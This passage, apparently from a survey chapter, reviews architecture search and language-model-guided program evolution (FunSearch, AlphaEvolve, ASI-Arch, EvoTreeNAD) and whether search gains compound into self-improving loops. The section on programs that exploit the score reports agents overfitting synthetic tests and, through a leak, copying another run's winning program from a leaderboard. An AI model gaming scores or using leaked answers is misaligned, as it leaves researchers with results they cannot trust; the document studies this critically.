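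As a model gets more compute, its loss falls towards a minimum that no amount of compute can remove. The part above that minimum often shrinks as a power of the compute. Take two invented designs, A and B, with *C* as the compute relative to the small test:

$$\text{excess loss}_A = C^{-0.10} \qquad\qquad \text{excess loss}_B = 1.1 \times C^{-0.12}$$

| Compute relative to the small test | Design A | Design B |
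|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.364 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.210 |

In the small test, B needs 2.2 times as much compute as A to reach the same loss, so a search would discard B. The curves cross at about 117 times the compute of the small test. At a million times the compute of the small test, A would need about six times as much as B.

Testing both designs at several sizes would reveal the problem, because B's disadvantage shrinks from 0.100 to 0.002 over the first hundredfold increase in compute. But each test at the larger size uses as much compute as 100 small ones, so a search can include such tests for only a few of the most promising designs. Random variation between training runs also makes small differences in slope hard to measure.

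### Transformer changes in a shared test

A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which let each token draw on information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Researchers have proposed many changes to both. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 of these changes in one codebase and compared them with a standard model of 223 million weights, keeping either the number of weights or the amount of computation about the same.

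Most of the changes that Narang and colleagues tested made no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, such as a different activation function (the non-linear function inside a layer), or made the model larger or slower. Others had been developed in the same codebase they used, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the software.

Some designs may have failed because the researchers kept the training settings fixed. They checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Two did better than the first attempt, but none matched the ordinary Transformer. They also asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

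### The Evolved Transformer at five sizes

One of the designs in this test was the Evolved Transformer, which came from the search whose energy use was disputed. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le of Google started the search from the original Transformer and scored candidates on translation. They used an extended version of the NASNet search space, so people again supplied the operations. The resulting design combines attention with convolutions.

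In Narang and colleagues' test, the Evolved Transformer needed 11% fewer operations than the ordinary Transformer but completed 12% fewer training steps per second. It scored almost the same on translation, the kind of task that had guided the search (26.58 against 26.62), but much lower on summarisation (10.76 against 17.78).

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at several sizes. These are the scores of two of them on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks:

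| Size | Weights, ordinary / evolved | Ordinary Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million / 19 million | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 60 million / 79 million | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 223 million / 218 million | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 738 million / 1.0 billion | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9 billion / 2.2 billion | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The evolved design leads at the two smallest sizes and trails at the other three. Its lead is weak evidence because the margins are small and it had more weights at those sizes. The "base" result is also uncertain, since Narang and colleagues had found the evolved design ahead on SuperGLUE at nearly the same size (73.67 against 71.66).

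Its later deficit is more convincing, because from the "base" size upwards it also did worse in pre-training and on both of the other groups of tasks. At the "large" size, it scored lower despite using 44% more computation per pass.

Of the ten architectures, the ordinary Transformer improved fastest as compute increased, although it wasn't the best at every size. Tay and colleagues suggest that the risk of using a new architecture at large scale may explain why most leading language models had kept close to the original design.

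### What a test at 1.2 billion weights can predict

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer modifications and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They compared 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the baseline) on 12 language benchmarks. At 1.2 billion weights, six appeared to help, six appeared to hurt and seven made no clear difference.

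With 19 comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

After correcting for this, only two modifications were significantly better than the baseline. One of them, HybridNorm, did well at the smaller size but failed at 3 billion weights, where its training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts.

The researchers successfully trained seven promising modifications at both sizes, and all seven beat the baseline each time, but their order changed completely. The modification that ranked first at 1.2 billion weights ranked sixth at 3 billion. Some of the reshuffling may be noise, because each modification had only one run at the larger size. Even so, the small test was more reliable for finding changes that helped than for picking the best one, which matters because a search usually returns the design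 that scored highest.

The choice of fitness score also matters. Replacing part of the attention calculation with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, raised validation loss by only 2.4% but cut average benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points. A search that scored designs by loss could have kept a change like this if it also saved computation.

### Gains that grow with compute

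Small tests can also underestimate a good design. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much.

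Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute used for notable models in 2023. They estimate that algorithms had by then become about 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM baseline. They attribute a factor of about 1,300 to two changes, the move to Transformers and a correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

Small tests produced a misleading rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that the number of weights and the amount of training data should grow in equal proportion. Other work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the experiments Kaplan's team ran. The two rules give similar results at the sizes the team tested but different results at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues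 estimate that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn.

These large figures are extrapolations. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, and a small error in a curve's slope produces a large error in the estimate when the curve is extended that far. The LSTM comparison also doesn't show a reversal, because the Transformer was already well ahead in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than others at small scale and better at large scale, but they don't demonstrate a case of it.

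*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why so much progress has favoured large scale. Researchers were scaling up compute, and this may have led them to develop algorithms that suit large models. If so, a search that tests only small models may find designs that suit small models.

Gains from separate changes can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains from changes one at a time. Multiplying those gains predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. A search that tests changes separately would overestimate their combined gain.

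### Swish and the gated layers in current models

The most widely used function to come out of a search is probably Swish, which Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found in 2017. They kept the networks fixed and searched for an activation function among combinations of simple mathematical functions. The result multiplies the input by its sigmoid:

$$\text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

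Swish turns an input of 2 into 1.76 and −1 into −0.27, whereas the usual function, ReLU, gives 2 and 0. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. But the search had rediscovered a function that people first proposed in 2016 and proposed again in early 2017.

Many language models now use Swish inside a layer called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer of Google proposed in 2020. The layer calculates two sets of values from its input, applies Swish to one set and multiplies the two sets together, a step called gating. Zhao and colleagues describe SwiGLU as part of the standard design in Llama 2 and 3, Qwen and Mistral.

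Narang and colleagues' results show how little of SwiGLU's gain comes from Swish:

| Feed-forward layer | Final pre-training loss |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 |
| Swish | 1.847 |
| Gating, no activation function | 1.798 |
| Gating with ReLU | 1.803 |
| Gating with GELU | 1.792 |
| Gating with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.789 |

Swish alone was slightly worse than ReLU. Gating without any activation function gave 0.040 of SwiGLU's total improvement of 0.049, and gating with GELU, a hand-designed function, did almost as well as SwiGLU. Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference between the GELU and Swish versions at 1.2 billion weights. Swish, which was found by search, is widely used, but most of SwiGLU's benefit comes from the gating that people added.

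People didn't fully understand the gating either. Shazeer recommended it based on its test results and offered no explanation of why it worked.

### Primer and the squared ReLU

*Primer* (2021) describes a second search by So and colleagues, following the Evolved Transformer. They wrote the Transformer as a program of basic operations and let evolution change it, much as the Lion search later did with AdamW. People still supplied the starting program, the operations and the training method. The two main discoveries were a small convolution inside the attention layers and a squared ReLU, which turns 3 into 9 and any negative number into 0.

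The paper reports that Primer needed a third of the compute to match a Transformer with 1.9 billion weights on a set of language tasks. Independent results for the squared ReLU alone are more modest. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison with SwiGLU, the squared ReLU raised average accuracy from 48.29% to 48.78% at 1.2 billion weights and from 49.89% to 50.83% at 3 billion. The first gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the second comes from a single run. By comparison, enlarging the SwiGLU baseline from 1.2 to 3 billion weights added 1.6 percentage points.

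The test left out Primer's convolutions, so it doesn't refute the larger claim. The squared ReLU is simpler than SwiGLU because it needs no gate, so it is useful even if it only scores about as well. Nvidia used it in its Nemotron-4 language models.

### EfficientNet: a searched network and a rule for enlarging it

Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le dealt with scale separately in EfficientNet, a family of image networks from 2019. They used a search to find a small network, rewarding both accuracy and low computation. People supplied the building blocks and a formula for enlarging the result. Each step up multiplies the number of layers by about 1.2, the width of each layer by 1.1 and the height and width of the picture by 1.15. Computation grows in proportion to the depth and to the squares of the other two, so each step multiplies it by

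$$1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.9$$

or roughly two. Tan and Le found the three numbers by testing combinations on the small network.

A large version, EfficientNet-B7, reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the enlarged AmoebaNet of 2018 with 66 million weights instead of 557 million. The searched design worked well at a larger size, but the scaling rule also improved hand-designed networks, so the search alone doesn't explain the result. EfficientNet became popular for image recognition, although many of the largest image models now use vision transformers.

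### Searching inside a trained language model

Some recent searches avoid having to scale up a design from small tests by starting with a large model that is already trained. *Puzzle* (2024), from Nvidia, searches for replacements for parts of such a model that need less computation or memory. It trains each replacement to imitate the output of the original part, a technique called distillation. An optimisation program then chooses the combination that should lose the least accuracy while meeting set requirements for speed and memory.

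Suppose a model has three layers that take 10 milliseconds each, and a faster version of each takes 4. Replacing the first layer adds 0.5 to the error, replacing the second adds 0.1 and replacing the third adds 0.2. To get the total under 20 milliseconds, we have to replace two layers, and the best choice is the second and third, with an estimated added error of 0.3.

For 80 layers with 50 options each, this approach needs 4,000 measurements, while there are about 10<sup>136</sup> possible combinations. It relies on the errors adding up roughly as expected, so the finished model gets further training to help its new parts work together.

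Nvidia used Puzzle to produce Nemotron-51B and Nemotron-49B, both designed to run on a single H100. It made Nemotron-51B from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Nvidia reports that Nemotron-51B generates text 2.17 times as fast as the original and keeps 98.4% of its accuracy. Nvidia has released both models, so architecture search has reached practical use in language models of this size.

Jet-Nemotron, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to attention. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which is slow for long texts. Faster versions keep a summary of fixed size instead. The search started with a trained model, kept its feed-forward weights fixed and looked for the few layers where full attention mattered most. It then compared faster replacements for the other layers, including one of the researchers' own design. They report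 that the model with 2 billion weights is about as accurate as other small models and generates very long texts up to 53.6 times as fast as one of them. Most of that advantage disappears with short texts, where full attention takes little computation.

### Which kinds of design have transferred

Small components have the best record of working in large models. Swish and the squared ReLU both work in language models far larger than the networks used in the searches, perhaps because they change only one simple calculation. However, their measured benefits in language models are small, and people had already found one of them before the searches. EfficientNet shows that a whole network found by search can also be enlarged successfully, at least for images and with a good scaling rule. The Evolved Transformer is the clearest failure, since its advantage didn't last as the models grew.

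Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron start with trained models, so they can measure each change at the size where it will be used. Their gains in speed are much larger than the gains in accuracy from parts found by search, but they mainly reduce the computing needed for abilities that models already have. A search for a new architecture that would make the largest models more capable still has to rely on small tests.

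## Language models as the source of proposed changes

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random. Since 2023, many searches have used a language model to write the changes, while testing and selecting programs as before. The model is trained on large amounts of code and text, including published research, so it can suggest edits that a programmer might try.

A language model usually needs seconds or minutes to write a program, whereas AutoML-Zero tested thousands per second on one processor core. Many of the language model's programs still don't run. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), a language model with 7 billion weights wrote 50 image networks, and only 22 worked. But a language model can make a large, coherent change in one edit, such as adding a skip connection and adjusting every line that depends on it. Random mutation would have to get each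 of those lines right separately.

### One cycle of the search

Suppose the task is to write a program that places two circles in a square with sides of length 1. The circles can't overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. One cycle goes like this:

1. **Choose.** The search picks a parent from its database of earlier programs. This one puts circles with radii of 0.25 and 0.30 in opposite corners, for a score of 0.55.
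2. **Build a prompt.** The prompt describes the task and includes the parent's code, its score, and usually some other programs for inspiration.
3. **Generate.** The language model writes a new program that enlarges the smaller circle to 0.28.
4. **Run.** A separate program runs the code and checks the result. The centres are now 0.594 apart, which is more than the 0.58 the two radii add up to, so the circles don't overlap.
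5. **Score.** The new program scores 0.58. The best possible score is about 0.586.
6. **Store.** The search adds the program and its score to the database.

If the model had enlarged the circle to 0.30, the centres would have been only 0.566 apart, so the circles would have overlapped and the checker would have rejected them. The model can also write a program that uses standard optimisation software to search for good positions.

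*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice in the first two steps the search strategy. The strategy selects the parent, the other programs to show and the kind of change to request, such as a small refinement or a complete redesign. Showing only the best programs would soon make all the candidates alike. In *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each prompt therefore includes five top-scoring programs and five chosen for variety.

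### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The approach became widely known through FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023. In FunSearch, people write most of the program and the language model rewrites one short function. One task was to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying in a line. The function gives each point a priority, and the fixed part of the program adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. For a grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each (6,561 points), FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with 496 in the largest set known before.

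AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole programs and optimise for several scores at once. According to *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), it was tested on more than 50 mathematical problems, matching or beating the best known solution on about 75% of them and setting a new record on about 20%. One record was for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, the standard fast method, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48.

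Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took only about 5% of the training time, which is why the overall gain was small. Google made all the measurements itself, comparing AlphaEvolve's results with rules and code it already used.

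Both savings come from running existing software more efficiently, not from a better network design. These tasks suit the method because a simulator or a timer can score each candidate quickly.

People still contributed to the mathematical results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers sometimes put their own ideas into the code, which helped the system find better ways to multiply matrices. The paper also describes a later study that applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, where a good formulation of the problem or a hint about a theorem could decide whether the search improved on the known result or got stuck.

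### ASI-Arch and other architecture searches

ASI-Arch, released in July 2025, applies the method to attention layers in language models. It started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed kind of attention that keeps a fixed-size summary. Its developers report 106 designs that beat the existing ones, from 1,773 experiments that took about 20,000 GPU-hours. That is about 830 GPU-days in total, or 11 GPU-hours per experiment.

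There are several reasons to doubt how much ASI-Arch discovered. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, point out that ASI-Arch's fitness score includes a language model's opinion of each design, and that a language model also judges whether a design is new. A design can therefore gain points by looking good to the model, even if it doesn't perform better. The experiments used small models, so the designs might lose their advantage at larger sizes, as the Evolved Transformer did. Some of the improvements could also be due to chance. If none of the designs were better and 5% of tests gave a false positive, 1,773 tests would produce about 89 apparent improvements. ASI-Arch reduced this risk by retesting promising designs in larger models.

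Liu, Liu and colleagues searched for networks that learn to imitate standard algorithms, starting from a hand-designed network. On one task, their method reached 83.74% accuracy after testing 57 candidates. They report that EvoPrompting, a Google method from 2023, needed 28.1 times as many, or about 1,600. The count of 57 excludes programs that failed the initial checks, and some of the reduction may come from a newer language model. Over all 30 tasks, their method averaged 83.91%, compared with 80.89% for EvoPrompting and 75.98% for the hand-designed network.

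### Autoresearch against classical tuning

In autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy, a language-model agent edits the training code of a small language model with about 50 million weights. Each version trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps the changes that improve the model's predictions on validation text. The predictions are scored in bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to correct them, so lower is better. The agent reached a score of about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials on a single GPU.

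An agent like this could invent a new architecture or simply adjust settings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that an agent that only adjusts settings offers little beyond existing tuning software. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared agents with tuning software on this task. They gave each method 24 hours of GPU time, not counting the time the language model spent writing proposals, and ran it three times. Some methods could change only 14 settings, such as the depth of the network and several learning rates, while others could edit any of the training code.

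| Method | What it could change | Average best score (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | – | 0.991 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid using Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

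TPE, a method published in 2011, compares the settings of good and bad past trials and proposes new settings that look more like those of the good trials. It adjusted 14 settings, while an agent using one of the strongest language models available at the time of the comparison was free to redesign the network. The two did equally well, since the difference of 0.0002 between their results is much smaller than the variation between runs.

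The Qwen agent did worse than random search when it could change only the settings, because it kept trying similar values. Other methods based on the same model often proposed networks too large for the GPU's memory, even though their prompts listed earlier failures. One did so in 61% of trials, compared with 11% for TPE.

The hybrid had the best score. It uses CMA-ES, a relative of the evolution strategies that trained VeLO, to keep track of promising regions of the search space and propose settings. In 30% of trials, the language model receives this information and can replace the proposed settings. The language model adds general knowledge about training, while CMA-ES keeps track of the search, which the language model does badly.

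### EvoTreeNAD: architecture search without a starting design

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) searches without a starting network or a list of permitted operations. One language model suggests a design or a change, and another writes the code. The search stores every network in a tree, with each new version attached to its parent.

The search decides which branch to develop by averaging the best scores among a network and all its descendants. Suppose one family has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and another has 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The second family has the higher overall average, 0.65 against 0.55. If only the top half of each family counts, the first has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.70, so its two low scores don't stop the search from developing it further. Using only the best score would also favour the first family, but one lucky result could then decide the choice.

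The best network had an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, with 7.0 million weights. A smaller network with 2.25 million weights had an error of 2.38%, while the DARTS network had 3.3 million weights and an error of 2.76%. Finding the best network took 0.63 GPU-days, but that figure covers only one of three search runs. The results for other methods come from their own publications, so differences in training could explain some of the advantage.

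Yu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with the same language model and 100 candidates per run for each strategy:

| How the search continues | CIFAR-10 accuracy in three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Every design starts from nothing | 96.94%, 96.59%, 96.60% | 96.71% |
| Continue only from the best new design | 96.34%, 96.92%, 97.06% | 96.77% |
| Family tree, average of all scores | 96.81%, 95.66%, 96.49% | 96.32% |
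| Family tree, average of the top scores | 97.39%, 97.26%, 97.11% | 97.25% |

The worst run of the full method beat the best run of every alternative. If all four strategies were equally good, a particular strategy would have a 1 in 220 chance of taking the top three places out of twelve. The full method made about a sixth fewer mistakes than the strategy of asking the language model for new designs each time. The way the evolution worked mattered, because the version that averaged all the scores did worse than using no evolution.

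Some open-ended searches use more compute. Zhao and colleagues used an estimated 132 GPU-days to find language models whose units communicate through pulses. They trained each candidate on two tasks and let the language model proposing changes rewrite only one repeated block within a fixed overall design.

### How much the evolutionary part adds

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple alternatives to evolution on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In the first, the language model writes many separate programs and the best is kept. In the second, the model is also shown some earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random instead of by score. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an openly available evolutionary system, and gave each method a budget of 20 dollars per problem.

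Separate sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the version that shows earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts could easily change, but selecting programs by score gave no clear advantage. The budget may have been too small for some problems, such as finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The three methods found 402 to 438, while AlphaEvolve, probably with a much larger budget, found 593.

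Describing the problem better helped more than improving the search. For one mathematical inequality, all the methods lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers themselves rewrote the problem so that it covered more functions and was easier to optimise, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482. The rewrite improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching the original version had.

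In another comparison, evolution without a language model did better on one measure. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) looks for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A conventional genetic algorithm scored 1,037 on a measure of how much information the codes can hold, compared with 704 for the language-model search, and needed 14,000 tests instead of 213,000. But only the language-model search had to account for how well the codes correct errors. On a measure that includes error correction, it reached 12.0, while codes from a related genetic algorithm scored at most 4.0.

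The EvoX results suggest that the search strategy can matter a great deal. When progress stalls, EvoX has a language model rewrite the rules for choosing parents and building prompts. With 100 candidates per problem, it did better than other evolutionary systems on 96% of its mathematics and computer systems tasks. When assigning AI models to GPUs, it scored 30.52, compared with 26.26 for the best other system and 21.89 for the best human solution. These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues, because a method that beats ShinkaEvolve may still be no better than simple sampling.

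For neural architectures, the EvoTreeNAD comparison is the most direct evidence, and it favours evolution. It covers one dataset and three runs per strategy.

### 2,100 model calls and 2,000,000 programs

Smith's *The Little Scientist*, first drafted in August 2026, started as an argument against evolutionary search. Its language-model agent follows the scientific method by stating a hypothesis, predicting the score, writing and testing a program, and comparing the result with the prediction. The task was to find short patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. The resulting program ran 11 times as fast as a widely used tool and averaged 0.842, compared with the tool's 0.803, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

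Smith says that the agent needed 2,100 model calls, while FunSearch generated 2,000,000 programs for a single problem. The second figure is about 950 times the first, but this is weak evidence of which method is more efficient, because the agent worked on DNA patterns and FunSearch on a problem in pure mathematics, and nobody ran both systems on the same task.

The units also differ. A FunSearch program is one short piece of code, while one of Smith's calls is a working session that uses about 106,000 tokens on average. Smith's total of 229 million tokens, divided among FunSearch's programs, would be only about 115 tokens each. FunSearch must have used more than that per program, but its total would be 950 times Smith's only if each program took over 100,000 tokens. Smith estimates the cost of the DNA search at a few hundred dollars and that of FunSearch at 800 to 1,400 dollars, so by these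 figures FunSearch cost only a few times as much.

Smith then tested whether the scientific method had helped and found that it had not. He compared ten versions of the agent, each allowed to test 15 programs per run, with the best of 15 programs written independently from a single prompt. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat this baseline. The full scientific procedure did worse than independent sampling, averaging 0.803 against about 0.846, and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

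The best version used the simplest prompt, which contained little more than the task, the starting program and the last attempt. It averaged 0.891 on the small synthetic tests used during the search. But on real DNA data, its best program scored 0.874, while the best independently written program scored 0.876.

Smith concludes that language-model agents only sample and recombine what they learned in training, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one task and one language model. The ten versions also mostly revised a single line of programs, so they don't directly test evolution with a large population. Three evolutionary systems that Smith ran on the same task scored between 0.85 and 0.86 on real data. One run of a modified version reached 0.882, the highest score in the study, but other runs didn't match it.

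### Recall or discovery

AutoML-Zero's random mutations used no knowledge of earlier research, whereas a language model has learned from papers and code that explain backpropagation, skip connections and most other successful techniques. If the model proposes one of these, it may be repeating what it learned in training. Existing knowledge therefore informs the proposed changes, even though the search still selects programs only by score.

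Researchers have tried several ways to tell whether a model discovered a solution or recalled it. Gideoni and colleagues used language models whose training data ended in January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve came out, so the models couldn't have memorised its answers. The models could still have learned from older work on the same problems. Prompts can also contain hints. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result and advice on where to put large and small circles. The system found its best published packing in all three runs with that prompt, and in one of three with a plain prompt.

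Yu and colleagues hid the names of the datasets from the language models. This makes it harder for the models to copy a network known to do well on CIFAR-10, but they can still use their general knowledge of image networks. The program also has to accept small colour pictures and choose between ten classes, which may be enough to identify the dataset.

Khalid and colleagues rejected any network whose code was too similar to code in their collection. They divided each program into short overlapping pieces and measured the overlap between two programs, *A* and *B*:

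$$J(A,B) = \frac{\text{pieces in both}}{\text{pieces in either}}$$

If two programs each have 100 distinct pieces and share 90 of them, the overlap is 90/110, or 0.82. The limit was about 0.9, so the new program would pass. The filter accepted 455 networks as new, but it could compare them only with that collection, not with the language model's training data. A familiar design written in unfamiliar code could also pass.

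A direct test of whether the model is recalling a design is to ask it for a solution many times without any feedback. If it produces the design straight away, the search was unnecessary. If the design appears only after many rounds of selection, recall is a less likely explanation, although the model may have remembered the individual parts. Researchers can also change the task so that known designs lose their advantage. When Zhao and colleagues converted 97 of ASI-Arch's designs into networks that communicate through pulses, only about 65% of pairs kept the same order of performance, so a search under those conditions can't succeed just by copying the previous winner.

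New records are better evidence of discovery than rediscoveries are. FunSearch couldn't have copied a set of 512 points if the largest published one had 496, although it may have used known methods to find it. For AI design, a strong test would be to train a language model only on text from before a major invention, such as the Transformer in 2017, and see whether a search using that model finds the invention.

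### Programs that exploit the score

A search favors any program that raises the score, including one that does so by exploiting mistakes in how people measure success. In one of Smith's runs, the score on the synthetic tests kept rising, while accuracy on real DNA data first improved from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Some of the highest-scoring programs found no patterns in real data. Repeated sampling had the same problem. The more independent programs Smith chose from, the more often the winner scored very well on the synthetic tests and badly on the real ones.

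Agents can also find answers they aren't supposed to have. A temporary data leak let two of Smith's runs read the study's leaderboard, and both submitted exact copies of another run's winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

The search for quantum codes had a different fault. It scored codes with a fast method that overestimated how well they correct errors. The researchers discovered this by checking the codes with a slower, more reliable method.

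Noise can mislead a search even when the scoring program works correctly. Gideoni and colleagues tested searches for better ways to combine several language-model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches picked procedures that had done well in only three rounds of testing, and the accuracy of these procedures fell on new problems. All of them did worse than a simple human-designed procedure that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

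## Whether gains from search speed up further search

A search that finds a better image network makes image classification more accurate, but the next search takes as much computation as before. In a loop, later searches use what earlier ones found. If a search finds an optimizer that halves training time, later searches that train their candidates with it need about half the computation and can look for further improvements sooner.

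A loop can still fade out unless each improvement leads to another at least as large. AlphaEvolve is part of a weak loop, because it uses Gemini to write programs and has cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But a search uses its computation to run Gemini and test programs, so faster training does little to reduce the computation needed for the next search.

### When a search pays for itself

Even without a loop, a search pays for itself if it costs less than it saves:

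$$C_{\text{search}} < s \times C_{\text{use}}$$

Here *s* is the fraction saved and *C*<sub>use</sub> is all the computation to which people apply the result.

Suppose a search uses 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, enough to train about 3,300 models with 50 million weights on a billion tokens each. If the search saves 1% of a training run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the size of the largest known run, it saves 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as it used.

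With a return that high, searches would break even if only one in 5,000 succeeded. But the full run is more than a billion times larger than each test, so a company would want to check the design at a larger size first. One check at 1% of the full run takes 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which uses up the whole saving. The search then saves compute overall only if the company uses the design in more than one run.

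In the opposite case, a search tests 1,000 candidates, each with 1% of the computation of a full run, so the search uses as much computation as ten full runs. If the winning design saves 1% per run, the company would have to use it in 1,000 full runs to recover that computation. If it planned only one run, no design could save enough, because even one that needed no computation would save only one run's worth.

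### What repetition adds

Now suppose the first search saves 1% and people repeat it, but each round saves only 0.8 times as much as the one before. As a share of the original computation, the total is

$$1\% + 0.8\% + 0.64\% + \dots = \frac{1\%}{1-0.8} = 5\%$$

Ten rounds save about 4.5%, and no number of rounds can save more than 5%. If every round takes 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, as in the first example, the 40th uses more compute than it saves on a single run.

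With a ratio of 1, there is no such limit. If each round saved 1% of the remaining computation, 100 rounds would save 63% of the original total.

Reducing the compute a search needs is not enough to keep the ratio at 1. If each candidate takes 1% less compute, the next search can test 1,010 candidates instead of 1,000. If the scores of random designs follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and ten more candidates raise that by about 0.003. Testing 10,000 candidates raises it only to 3.85. Smaller gains are also harder to detect because random variation between training runs averages out slowly. Confirming a gain one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many runs.

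For the gains not to shrink, each round would have to improve the next round's proposals or scores enough to make up for this. The search space would also have to contain better designs after each round. AutoML-Zero, for example, could not add loops to its own set of instructions.

### Optimizers that train each other

The most direct experiment on such a loop used learned optimizers, neural networks of the same kind as VeLO. A hand-designed optimizer normally trains them. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) showed that a finished learned optimizer could train new ones from scratch. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues started without a finished one, giving ten learned optimizers random weights and having them train each other.

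The experiment had three levels. At the lowest, a learned optimizer trained ordinary models, such as image classifiers. At the middle level, a second learned optimizer adjusted the first one's weights so that it trained those models better. At the top, an evolutionary procedure selected which optimizers to keep. About every three hours, it tested two randomly chosen optimizers on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights and the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, it then replaced that training optimizer with another from the population.

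At first, the optimizers learned slowly or made their models worse, because the optimizers training them were themselves untrained. After several days, they performed as well as Adam did with one fixed learning rate for every task. As the optimizers improved, they also became better at training optimizers, so progress sped up. They eventually beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

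This shows that a loop can speed itself up, at least while the optimizers go from useless to good. Metz and colleagues don't show that the acceleration continued after that. They also don't compare the method with ordinary training on the same computing budget, so it may have used more computation than training with Adam would have. The run took ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores. If it used them all, that is five million core-days, about five times the estimated total for all 20 AutoML-Zero image experiments.

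The comparison with Adam used the same kinds of task the optimizers had trained on. People chose those tasks, designed the networks inside the optimizers and wrote the evolutionary procedure, and the loop could not change any of these.

Later results give little sign of runaway improvement. VeLO, which came a year later, did badly on much larger models. Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023) write in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* that problems with stability and generalisation still limited the practical use of learned optimizers, and that these optimizers are hard to improve because people don't fully understand how they work.

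### How strong the loop is in AI research

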